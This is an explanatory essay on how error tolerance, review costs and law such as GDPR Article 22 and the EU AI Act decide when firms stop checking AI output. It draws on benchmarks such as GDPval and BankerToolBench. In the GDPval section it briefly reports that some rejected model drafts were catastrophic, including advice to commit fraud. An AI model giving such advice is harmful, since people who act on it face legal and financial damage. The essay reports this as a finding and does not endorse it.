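# How tolerable error rates and review costs decide which tasks AI takes over first

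## Why doing most of a task is not the same as replacing the worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft reports, translate contracts, answer customers and write software, but in much of this work a person still reads the draft, takes over the awkward cases, or does the parts the system cannot do. Researchers disagree about how long firms will keep paying for that person. One argument is that the answer depends on how many errors the work can tolerate and how much it costs to check for them. If that is right, AI could improve for years with little effect on who does the work, and then one more modest improvement could make the person unnecessary.

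Confino (2025), in *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*, reported David Solomon's view that AI could write 95% of a prospectus in minutes. A prospectus is the long document a company files before it sells shares to the public, and bankers used to spend weeks on one. It is unclear from Solomon's figure who would write the remaining 5% and find the mistakes in the AI's draft.

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own using tools such as spreadsheets and databases, on similar work. They assembled 100 assignments of the kind a senior banker gives a junior one, with the help of 502 current and former bankers. One example is a merger model, a spreadsheet that works out what happens to a company's earnings if it buys another. Human bankers needed five hours on average for each assignment, and up to 21. The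 agents took roughly 12 to 30 minutes in the configurations the team timed. Bankers rated a set of the results on a five-point scale and found none fit to send as they stood. On a looser standard, close to "needs light edits", the best model (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) passed 16% of the assignments. More than half of the bankers would still have used the drafts as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

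A draft that is mostly right can still contain mistakes that make it unusable. One agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to a company's revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses, which overstated the revenue. Another gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A client who spots either error will distrust the rest of the work. Lau and colleagues note that even a file scoring above 95 out of 100 on their grading scheme could be unfit to send.

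Newer models do better on work of this general kind. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of core financial analyst tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led at the end of October 2026 with 65.4%. But checking does not fall in proportion as scores rise. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of single attempts, and no model got more than 54% of the questions right on all five. Unless something marks the doubtful answers, a firm using such a model does not know which third is wrong and has to check them all.

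### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a unit of work, such as building a merger model, with an output that someone can judge right or wrong. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does for pay. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and keeps up with research. A system that reads X-rays perfectly would take over one of these tasks, and the hospital would still have to decide what to do about the others.

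Forecasts of AI's effect on work often start from a measure called exposure, an estimate of what AI could technically do. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which classifies tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A separate category covers tasks that would need extra software built on top of the model. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how these figures spread through later policy research, above all the estimate that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had half or more.

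A task can take half as long and still need a person. Suppose the merger model takes two and a half hours instead of five, and the worker spends all of that time checking and repairing an AI draft. The task meets the definition of exposure, just as it would if AI built the model without any human work. The exposure score is therefore the same whether the worker does the task faster or is no longer needed for it, and that is the difference that matters most to the worker.

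Even when AI can do a task, automating it may cost more than the labour it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* imagines a small bakery where checking food quality makes up about 6% of the five bakers' work. A camera system could do the checking, but it would cost far more than the labour it would save, which is worth about $14,000 a year. A large industrial bakery might find the same technology worth buying. The paper estimated that, measured by pay, only 23% of the US work open to computer vision (software that interprets images) was worth automating. That share could reach 88% if vendors spread the cost of adapting systems over whole industries and kept prices competitive.

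Exposure scores also go out of date. The 2023 scores describe what GPT-4 could do, and Lund and colleagues report that when a replication used three 2026 models as raters, the average scores diverged 3.6-fold. Updating the scores would help, but they still would not predict what firms will do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that such measures assess feasibility and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms adopt AI.

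*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, and one does not necessarily lead to the next. Exposure does help predict adoption. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares exposure with reported use of generative AI in 141 occupations, where adoption ranged from 5% to 87%, and finds that changes in an occupation's exposure predicted adoption better than its level of exposure did. But *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which studies how people configure AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, finds that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so.

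The last stage is the least predictable. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations with many routine tasks that computers could take over. Over about four decades, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% and their wages rose by 39%, while the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. They argue that software took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, so fewer people could do the remaining work, but took over the inventory clerks' more skilled tasks, so more people could do what was left. A single exposure score for "routine work" would not have predicted these different outcomes.

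### The forms of partial automation

Early economic models of automation mostly treated it as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree, with a firm choosing how good a system to pay for and how much work to leave to people. The work left to people in partial automation can take quite different forms, and radiology can illustrate all of them.

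People can check every output. For example, the AI writes a report on each scan, and a radiologist reviews both before the treating doctor sees them. The radiologist's time then depends on the number of scans and hardly on the number of errors, because a correct report takes about as long to verify as a wrong one.

An AI can process some cases and pass the rest to a person, which is usually called escalation. For example, it can clear the scans that look plainly normal and leave the others to a radiologist. As the system improves, it can handle more of the scans, and the radiologist's workload gradually shrinks.

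People can also do some of the steps in a task while AI does the others. On every scan, the AI narrows a long list of possible findings to a short one, and the radiologist decides among those left. Li and colleagues give the example of casino managers, who walk among the tables watching for cheats. Cameras and software can pick out odd betting patterns and suspicious hand movements, but they cannot hear players whispering to each other. Better image recognition will not change that, so managers will keep this part of the work until some other system can listen.

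Existing scales tend to group these arrangements together. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates tasks on four levels, from no meaningful role for AI to full delegation. Its partial delegation level covers work in which a person must either perform at least one essential step or review and correct the result before use. This grouping is reasonable for measuring how much AI can take on, but it makes it harder to predict how suddenly people will stop spending time on a task. A firm can decide at any time to stop reviewing every result, whereas a person has to keep performing an essential step until AI becomes able to do it.

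Unlike all of these, unreviewed automation means people use the AI's output without anyone checking each item. Someone may still inspect a sample, watch the overall results or answer complaints. Lau and colleagues cite high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares too fast for a person to approve each order. Trading firms handed over the whole process once the systems had proved reliable at scale, and by the 2010s high-frequency and other algorithmic strategies made up about half of US share trades. In merger models, by contrast, bankers use AI for parts of the work and keep a person in charge of the whole.

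### The argument for sudden change

Why might work pass quickly from constant checking to none? The argument has five premises.

1. AI error rates fall. The AI error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters, before anyone checks them.
2. Each task has a break-even error rate. It depends on the cost of an escaped error, meaning one still in the output when someone uses it, and on the cost of review.
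3. Above the break-even rate people check the outputs, and below it they stop.
4. Human time per unit of output therefore drops sharply when the AI error rate crosses that line.
5. Jobs therefore disappear suddenly.

In a hypothetical case, a banker needs two hours to check an AI-drafted merger model and another hour to repair it if it contains an error. When half the drafts contain an error, the work takes two and a half hours on average. If the AI improves until only one draft in ten has an error, the average falls to two hours and six minutes. Cutting errors by 80% saves only 16% of the banker's time because every draft still needs the two-hour check. If the break-even rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch, is just under one in ten, the next small improvement lets the bank drop the check and accept an occasional error.

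A gradual technical trend can therefore lead to an abrupt change at work, and a long period in which people keep checking does not prove that they always will. The third premise is less secure than the others, however, because it treats checking purely as a matter of cost. A client or a law may require a check even when it costs more than it saves, and a firm has to know its AI error rate before it can tell whether it does.

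A firm may also stop checking an AI's work because checking has become more expensive, even if the AI has not improved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on the expert's wage and how long an error can go undetected. The paper warns that if experts' time becomes more expensive, firms could have an incentive to run agents in high-stakes work even when they cannot afford to oversee them. People would then leave the process while the AI's work still needed checking.

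Even if review were free, firms might have reason to drop the person because the AI decides more accurately alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines AI advice with their own judgement without noticing how much the two rest on the same information, and so counts some of it twice. In the model, a sufficiently capable AI always makes better decisions alone than the person using it does. If the two sources overlap heavily, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the unaided person. With only moderate overlap, the AI has to be better than the unaided person by some margin, because until then its advice still helps.

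The fourth premise fits the arrangement in which people check every output. It fits less well where people handle some of the cases, because easy cases may reach the threshold years before hard ones, and it does not follow at all where a person performs a step the AI cannot. The fifth premise assumes even more. Displacement means a fall in the number of people employed, or in their hours or pay, because AI does their tasks. Hours saved on one task lead to sudden displacement only if the task fills most of the job, lower prices don't bring in enough new orders to keep the workers busy, and many employers reach the threshold at about the same time. A bank that saves two hours on each merger model could dismiss analysts or ask them for more models.

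Li and colleagues argue instead that each further gain in accuracy costs more as a system nears perfection, so firms often stop short of it and keep people for the remaining work. Cases also differ in difficulty and jobs include many tasks, so where AI does replace workers, it does so gradually.

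## How many errors a task can tolerate

A task's tolerable error rate is the highest rate of uncaught errors that the user of the output will accept or the law allows. Whether a firm can use AI output without checking it depends first on this rate, because the AI's own error rate has to be below it. If someone checks every draft, an AI that is often wrong can still meet the standard, because the checker removes most of the errors.

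If an AI writes a product blurb that describes a blue jumper as green, the shop corrects the web page and perhaps refunds a customer. If it misplaces the decimal point in a prescription, the patient may die. A shop might therefore accept one wrong blurb in twenty, but no hospital would accept that error rate for drug doses.

The name of a task is only a rough guide to how many errors it can tolerate. A blurb that wrongly calls a snack nut-free can kill someone, while rounding a dose of 498 milligrams to 500 will usually harm nobody. A firm therefore needs to know which kinds of errors its AI makes as well as how many, and it may need a separate tolerance for each kind.

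An error does less harm if someone can undo it, which often depends on how soon someone notices it. The AI-drafted slides that gave two different figures for one company's revenue would embarrass a bank at the first meeting, and an analyst could fix them that evening. The merger model that counted cost savings as revenue could go unnoticed until the two companies had merged. Delay also lets errors accumulate. If an AI sends 1,000 letters a day and nobody notices a mistake in them for a month, the firm has about 30,000 letters to correct.

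Firms also have the most reason to care about the costs they bear themselves. If customers bear nine-tenths of the cost of an error, the firm can profitably let through ten times as many errors as it could if it bore the full cost. The firm may then tolerate an error rate far above what its customers would accept if they knew about it.

People make errors too, and organisations have adapted to them. Shops take returns, and pharmacists query prescriptions that look odd. Users who already tolerate a certain rate of human error have some reason to accept the same rate from a machine, at least if it makes the same kinds of errors.

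### Putting a price on an error

A firm can work out how costly errors have to be before AI stops being worth using. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a measure called the break-even defect cost. It requires two comparisons between work done with AI and the same work done without it: how long the worker takes, and how many errors remain in the finished output. An auditor who does not know which outputs involved AI should count the errors. Then:

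break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. It then saves 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra error (18 ÷ 0.03), so using it saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than ten hours to deal with.

The same equation gives a tolerable error rate when the loss from an error is known. The number of extra errors a firm can tolerate per task is the minutes saved per task divided by the minutes lost to each error. If AI saves ten minutes on a blurb and a wrong one takes 100 minutes to fix, the shop can tolerate up to ten extra errors per hundred blurbs. If AI saves ten minutes on a prescription and a wrong dose does harm equivalent to losing a million minutes, the hospital can tolerate one extra error in 100,000. Few patients would agree to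 even that, since they would suffer the harm while the hospital saved the time. The equation gives the rate at which the time saved equals the total loss, but the people who bear the errors may insist on a lower one.

The best-known data for such a calculation come from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on management consultants. The team chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that OpenAI's GPT-4 handled badly. Some consultants did it without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

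| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | about 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | about 47 minutes |

Over a hundred tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 and the overview spent 1,150 fewer minutes and gave 24.5 more wrong answers than those without AI. AI therefore saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes. Redoing the task would take nearly 38 of those minutes, leaving about nine to discover the mistake and undo its effects. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off. If a wrong recommendation wasted ten hours of a client's time, the time saved would make up for about two extra wrong answers per hundred tasks.

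These results are from 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so they don't show how often a current model would fail at the task. The task was also chosen to show the model's weakness. On other tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants using it were about 25% faster and did better work, so there were no extra errors to weigh against the time saved. AI can also slow people down while improving their work. Lijo cites a study in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better. A tool like that makes sense only where avoiding errors is worth the extra time.

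It is also unclear why the consultants let so many errors through. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked less because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations. If the low stakes were the reason, the consultants might have checked more carefully in real work and so saved less time.

### Why average accuracy misleads

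The break-even calculation assigns every error the same cost, and a headline accuracy figure doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Two systems that each make ten errors in a thousand outputs are both 99% accurate, but their errors can take very different amounts of time to fix. If each of the first system's errors takes 20 minutes, the total is 200 minutes. If the second system makes nine such errors and one that takes 10,000 minutes, the total is 10,180 minutes, about 50 times as much.

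Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a sample of outputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. To show that its AI gets fewer than one dose in 100,000 wrong, a hospital would need to audit about 300,000 doses and find no errors. A shop that could accept one wrong blurb in twenty would need to check about 60 blurbs and find no errors.

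Averages also hide whether errors occur together. Suppose one system makes scattered mistakes in 1% of 10,000 invoices, while another has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule and getting all 10,000 wrong. Both average 100 wrong invoices. A firm can deal with 100 complaints over a year more easily than with 10,000 in the same week. However, a single correction may fix all the errors that share a cause, once someone has noticed the problem.

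Using several AI systems does not always spread this risk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Fifteen of the 18 models made errors on one spatial reasoning question, although the models rarely failed three closely related ones. A firm that switched from one of those 15 models to another would still have had the same weakness.

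The test was mainly meant to measure consistency. It had 136 families of questions, each with four versions of the same problem that differed in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Each model answered every question six times. The team used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single attempt, and how often it would be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each version four times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on getting all 16 right.

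Small differences in average accuracy became large when a model had to be right on all 16 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind under that requirement.

The errors were unevenly spread, though. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Many of its errors were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A firm testing a system will find a repeated error as soon as the test includes a case that triggers it, but an intermittent error can be missed in testing and appear later in use.

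While building the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so error rates on ordinary work should be lower. The models had no outside tools, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little for text-only tasks. Sixteen correct answers in a row is also a higher standard than many tasks need. A shop that publishes 16 blurbs and gets one wrong only has to fix that one. Consistency matters more when one bad output spoils the others, as a wrong figure can in a set of accounts, or when a firm hopes to stop checking after a few successful trials.

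### Matching human error rates

The break-even calculation counts only the errors that AI adds, so it already accounts for the common objection that AI need only be as accurate as the people it replaces. Consultants working without AI got 15.5% of answers wrong in the experiment, so demanding perfection from AI would hold it to a higher standard than people. If AI is faster and lets through no more errors than people do, no added errors offset the time it saves.

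But an AI that gets more blurbs wrong than a copywriter may still be worth using if the errors are easy to fix. Matching the human rate is also not always enough, because two workers with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, people working alone were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each family. The best models' averages were higher, even though the team had dropped questions that too many people got wrong. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the tasks where the models were least accurate, but the models almost always solved the logic problems that people found hardest. In general, the kinds of question that were easier for people were harder for models.

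Many safeguards are designed to catch the mistakes people tend to make. An accounts department may have a second clerk look for swapped digits, a common human error, but have no check for invoice lines that a clerk would never miss. If an AI misses such lines, its errors could cost the firm more than the clerk's, even if it makes fewer. The firm could add a new check, but it would have to pay for it.

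A fair comparison of AI and human error rates also has to count the errors left in the finished work. In many jobs a colleague reviews the work before anyone relies on it and catches some of the first worker's errors. An AI that matches the first worker's error rate, but whose work isn't reviewed, would let more errors reach the user. The comparison should take account of how much harm the errors do and whether they occur together.

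### When the law requires a person

The law can lower the tolerable error rate by making a firm pay for its mistakes. In the United States, for example, investors can sue a company and the banks that sell its shares over a serious misstatement in a prospectus. The banks may then bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall only on investors, so they have more reason to have a person review what the AI has drafted. A firm could still skip the review if the AI were accurate enough that the expected damages were less than the cost of the reviewer.

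The law can require a person to be involved however accurate the AI is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, including decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

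The EU may relax this rule. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 and, according to AK Europa, wanted to move away from the general ban. National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, have been more cautious. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A June draft of the governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the right but makes the exception for contracts easier to use, since a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

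The governments agreed their position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament could start only once Parliament had settled its own position. Until the two agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies. If the final text keeps the June wording, lenders and insurers will find it easier to justify automated decisions on contracts, and the cost of errors will matter more when they decide whether to keep a person involved.

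The EU's AI Act has separate human oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The rules for these stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that some high-risk rules will wait until 2028. Those rules cover AI built into products such as medical devices.

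For most high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight but not a human check of each output. Providers must design the systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. A bank might meet this duty with a few supervisors for thousands of credit decisions. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, even if the system is more accurate than they are.

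## What it costs to check an AI's output

When the law or a low tolerance for errors requires a person to check AI output, the cost of that review limits how much the AI can save. Review cost is the time and money spent checking the output, excluding any spent fixing errors. It depends on how long the output takes to read, who can judge it, how easily that person can find out whether it is correct, and how long an error could go unnoticed.

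Longer output takes longer to read, so an AI that writes 60 pages where a person would have written ten makes its work slower to check.

Checking can also require expertise, which costs money. Anyone can see that a product photo shows the wrong jumper, but only a tax specialist can judge whether a tax scheme will survive an audit. An hour of expert checking therefore often costs as much as an hour of doing the work, or more if a senior employee reviews what a junior one would have written.

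Even an expert can't tell whether a figure is right just by looking at it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' official filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Most of the work in a proper check is finding out what is true, which is relatively easy for this brief because the filings are public.

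Delay adds to the cost of checking because someone has to bear the risk until the error shows. A programmer learns within seconds that a program won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that an AI's assessment of a start-up was wrong, after the money is gone.

### When checking is as hard as doing

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A spreadsheet can recheck the sum of a long column of numbers almost instantly. Software can be quick to check too, if someone has written tests that a computer can run. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI reached its answer, because a reliable procedure shows whether it is right.

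Checking a legal opinion can cost about as much as writing it. Suppose an AI writes ten pages on whether a client can end a contract early. A lawyer might read them in half an hour and look up the cited cases in another hour. But the worst mistake may be a case the opinion leaves out, and the lawyer may have to repeat the research to find it, unless they know the field well enough to notice the gap.

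Forecasts can be even harder to check. An accountant can confirm that a sales forecast uses last year's figures correctly, but nobody can look up next year's sales. Even after the year ends, one result is weak evidence about the forecast. If the AI gave sales a 70% chance of growing and they fell, that estimate may still have been right, and the firm would need to compare many similar forecasts with their results to find out.

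Some parts of a document can be easier to check than others. A banker can trace every formula in a merger model within a few hours, but has no quick way to verify the assumption that the combined company will grow by 4% a year.

### How review limits speed

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, estimated how long experts take to check AI work. Professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, engineers and film editors, created assignments based on their own work. Other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's, without labels to show which was which. On the 220 assignments that OpenAI published, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt.

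GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, some 90 times as fast as the expert, who took 404 minutes. But if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even a perfect model that worked instantly would make the process only 3.7 times as fast as working without AI. If the model were also free, the cost would fall from $361 for the expert's work to $86 for the review, a factor of 4.2.

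GPT-5 was far from perfect, so Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time to do the task alone, and w the share of drafts the expert accepts. The estimate of w is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work to the human's, which was 39% for GPT-5. The expected time is M + (R + (1 − w) × H), or 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, which is about 360 minutes and 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone.

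The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. If every attempt has the same chance of success, this takes 1 ÷ w attempts on average, and the expected time becomes (M + R) ÷ w. For GPT-5 that is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Experts preferred its work | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
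| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

In these 2025 results, experts would have lost time with GPT-4o because they would usually have spent nearly two hours on a draft and then done the task themselves anyway. Under the formula, trying the AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. Crossing this threshold changes little, since a model just above it saves only a few minutes.

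The estimates for GPT-5 are probably too low because they assume that experts throw away every draft they don't prefer. Lijo drops this assumption. If repairing a rejected draft took no time, the work would be 3.56 times as fast, so the true figure is between 1.12 and 3.56.

Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing drafts were, and the ratings suggest a figure well above the minimum. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts had redone just that share of the drafts and used the rest unchanged, the work would have been about 2.2 times as fast, though often slightly worse than the human version. About 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The time estimates leave out the harm from such mistakes and assume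 that the reviewer catches them all.

The 109 minutes comes from graders, so it is only a rough guide to review time at work. A manager who approves the same type of document every week might be quicker. Someone who has to sign the report might take longer, because they may have to trace every figure, while a grader can decide which of two reports is better without doing so. The calculation also compares reviewed AI work with unreviewed human work. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes reviewing the human version too, the ceiling rises from 3.7 to 4.7.

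Later models produce acceptable drafts much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These scores count ties as well as wins, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5's 39%. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% with ties counted.

If an expert accepts ties, and drafting and review take as long as they did with GPT-5, the one-try formula implies that the expert would work 1.24 times as fast with a model that scores 47.6% and 2.3 times as fast with one that scores 84.9%. Review would take up about a third of the remaining time with the weaker model and more than 60% with the better one. As a model approaches a perfect score, a firm can therefore gain more from shortening review and less from improving the model.

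More recent GDPval scores are harder to use in this way. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only a rating on GDPval-AA, a version of the test in which judges compare pairs of results, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This rating ranks the models but doesn't measure how often an expert would accept their work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (2026).

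Other evidence suggests that the newest models still need review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of human staff. The best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met that standard.

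### Two cost curves

If AI work keeps getting cheaper to produce and checking does not, checking will make up more and more of the cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu build a theory of automation on this difference. Simplified, their two cost curves are:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

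The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the output depends on people, who gain experience slowly. Experience helps because experts can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but experts also charge more. A lawyer who checks contracts twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per contract.

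In the model, firms automate a task when AI does it for less than the human wage. They can afford to verify the result when checking it costs less than a budget that depends on the task's value. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up expenses |
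| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Forecasting a market ten years ahead |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Fixing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Building trust with a client |

The Runaway Risk zone matters most for the argument about sudden change, because firms there have an incentive to use unchecked AI output. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify to widen. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so fewer of them will become expert checkers if AI takes over the routine tasks. The remaining experts' corrections will also become training data that helps AI take on more of their work.

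The cost curves are assumptions, and the one for verification is questionable. If one legal opinion will face a court next month and another of the same length will face one in five years, the formula makes the second 60 times as expensive to verify, even if a specialist could read either in an hour. That is a reasonable measure of how long someone bears the risk, but the specialist would charge the same for both. The formula also leaves out the length of the output and any tools that do part of the checking.

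MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, goes further and describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. The paper allows for ways to lower the cost of checking, such as tools that condense an AI's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and simulations that train experts faster.

### Cheaper ways to check

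Tools such as automatic tests can reduce how much people have to read, even though people may not read any faster in future. Once someone has written the tests, running them again costs almost nothing. People then spend their time deciding what to test, and errors that the tests don't cover go unnoticed.

Citing sources makes an AI's output easier to check when the correct answer is recorded somewhere but takes time to find. If an AI links each figure in a brief to the exact line of the company's filing, an analyst can compare the two in seconds. The analyst still has to open the link, because a real document may not support the claim. Links don't help a reviewer find omissions, such as a case that should have been cited in a legal opinion.

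Formal proof reduces the work of checking the most. In the programming language Lean, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains some kind of order, and that the proof later passed a check in Lean. A mathematician who relies on such a check mainly has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended theorem, rather than follow the argument, however long it is. But few employers can state what they want so precisely, and there is no formal definition of, for example, a good marketing plan.

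AI reviewers are the most important challenge to the idea that verification depends on human time, because they can be used on almost any kind of work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. By this measure the grader was nearly as good as a second expert, and it was faster and cheaper. The experts' disagreements also show that many of these tasks had no clear right answer.

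AI can also catch some of its own mistakes. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, the share of runs in which it looked at images of its work rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. These gains took no extra human time, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

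An AI reviewer is less useful if it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose an AI makes an error in 10% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of outputs still contain an error after review. But if 40% of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the reviewer misses all of those and catches only 90% of the rest, which leaves errors in 4.6% of outputs. A second reviewer of the same kind lowers that only to about 4.1%, and adding more can't lower it below 4%.

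Models can share errors, as when 15 of the 18 tested by Kelly and colleagues got the same spatial reasoning question wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that using AI to verify AI can therefore create false confidence. A firm can reduce the risk by choosing a reviewer with different weaknesses and giving it the original documents as well as the draft. Information about the draft can also bias the reviewer. Lijo cites one study in which AI judges stuck close to earlier scores even when warned to disregard them, and another in which AI code reviewers found faults again once researchers removed misleading information about the code.

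Cheaper checks therefore weaken the claim that verification must stay tied to human time, especially where a computer can determine by itself whether an output is correct. The claim is stronger for forecasts and legal strategy, where an AI reviewer can offer a second opinion but is no better placed to know the right answer than the first AI was. Someone also has to measure how many errors the AI reviewer misses by checking a sample of its work another way.

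### Why people miss rare errors

A human reviewer probably has different blind spots from an AI, but people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a find.

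Even experts miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed a set of breast X-rays into radiologists' everyday screening work, where cancer is rare, and also showed the set to radiologists in a test where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the test.

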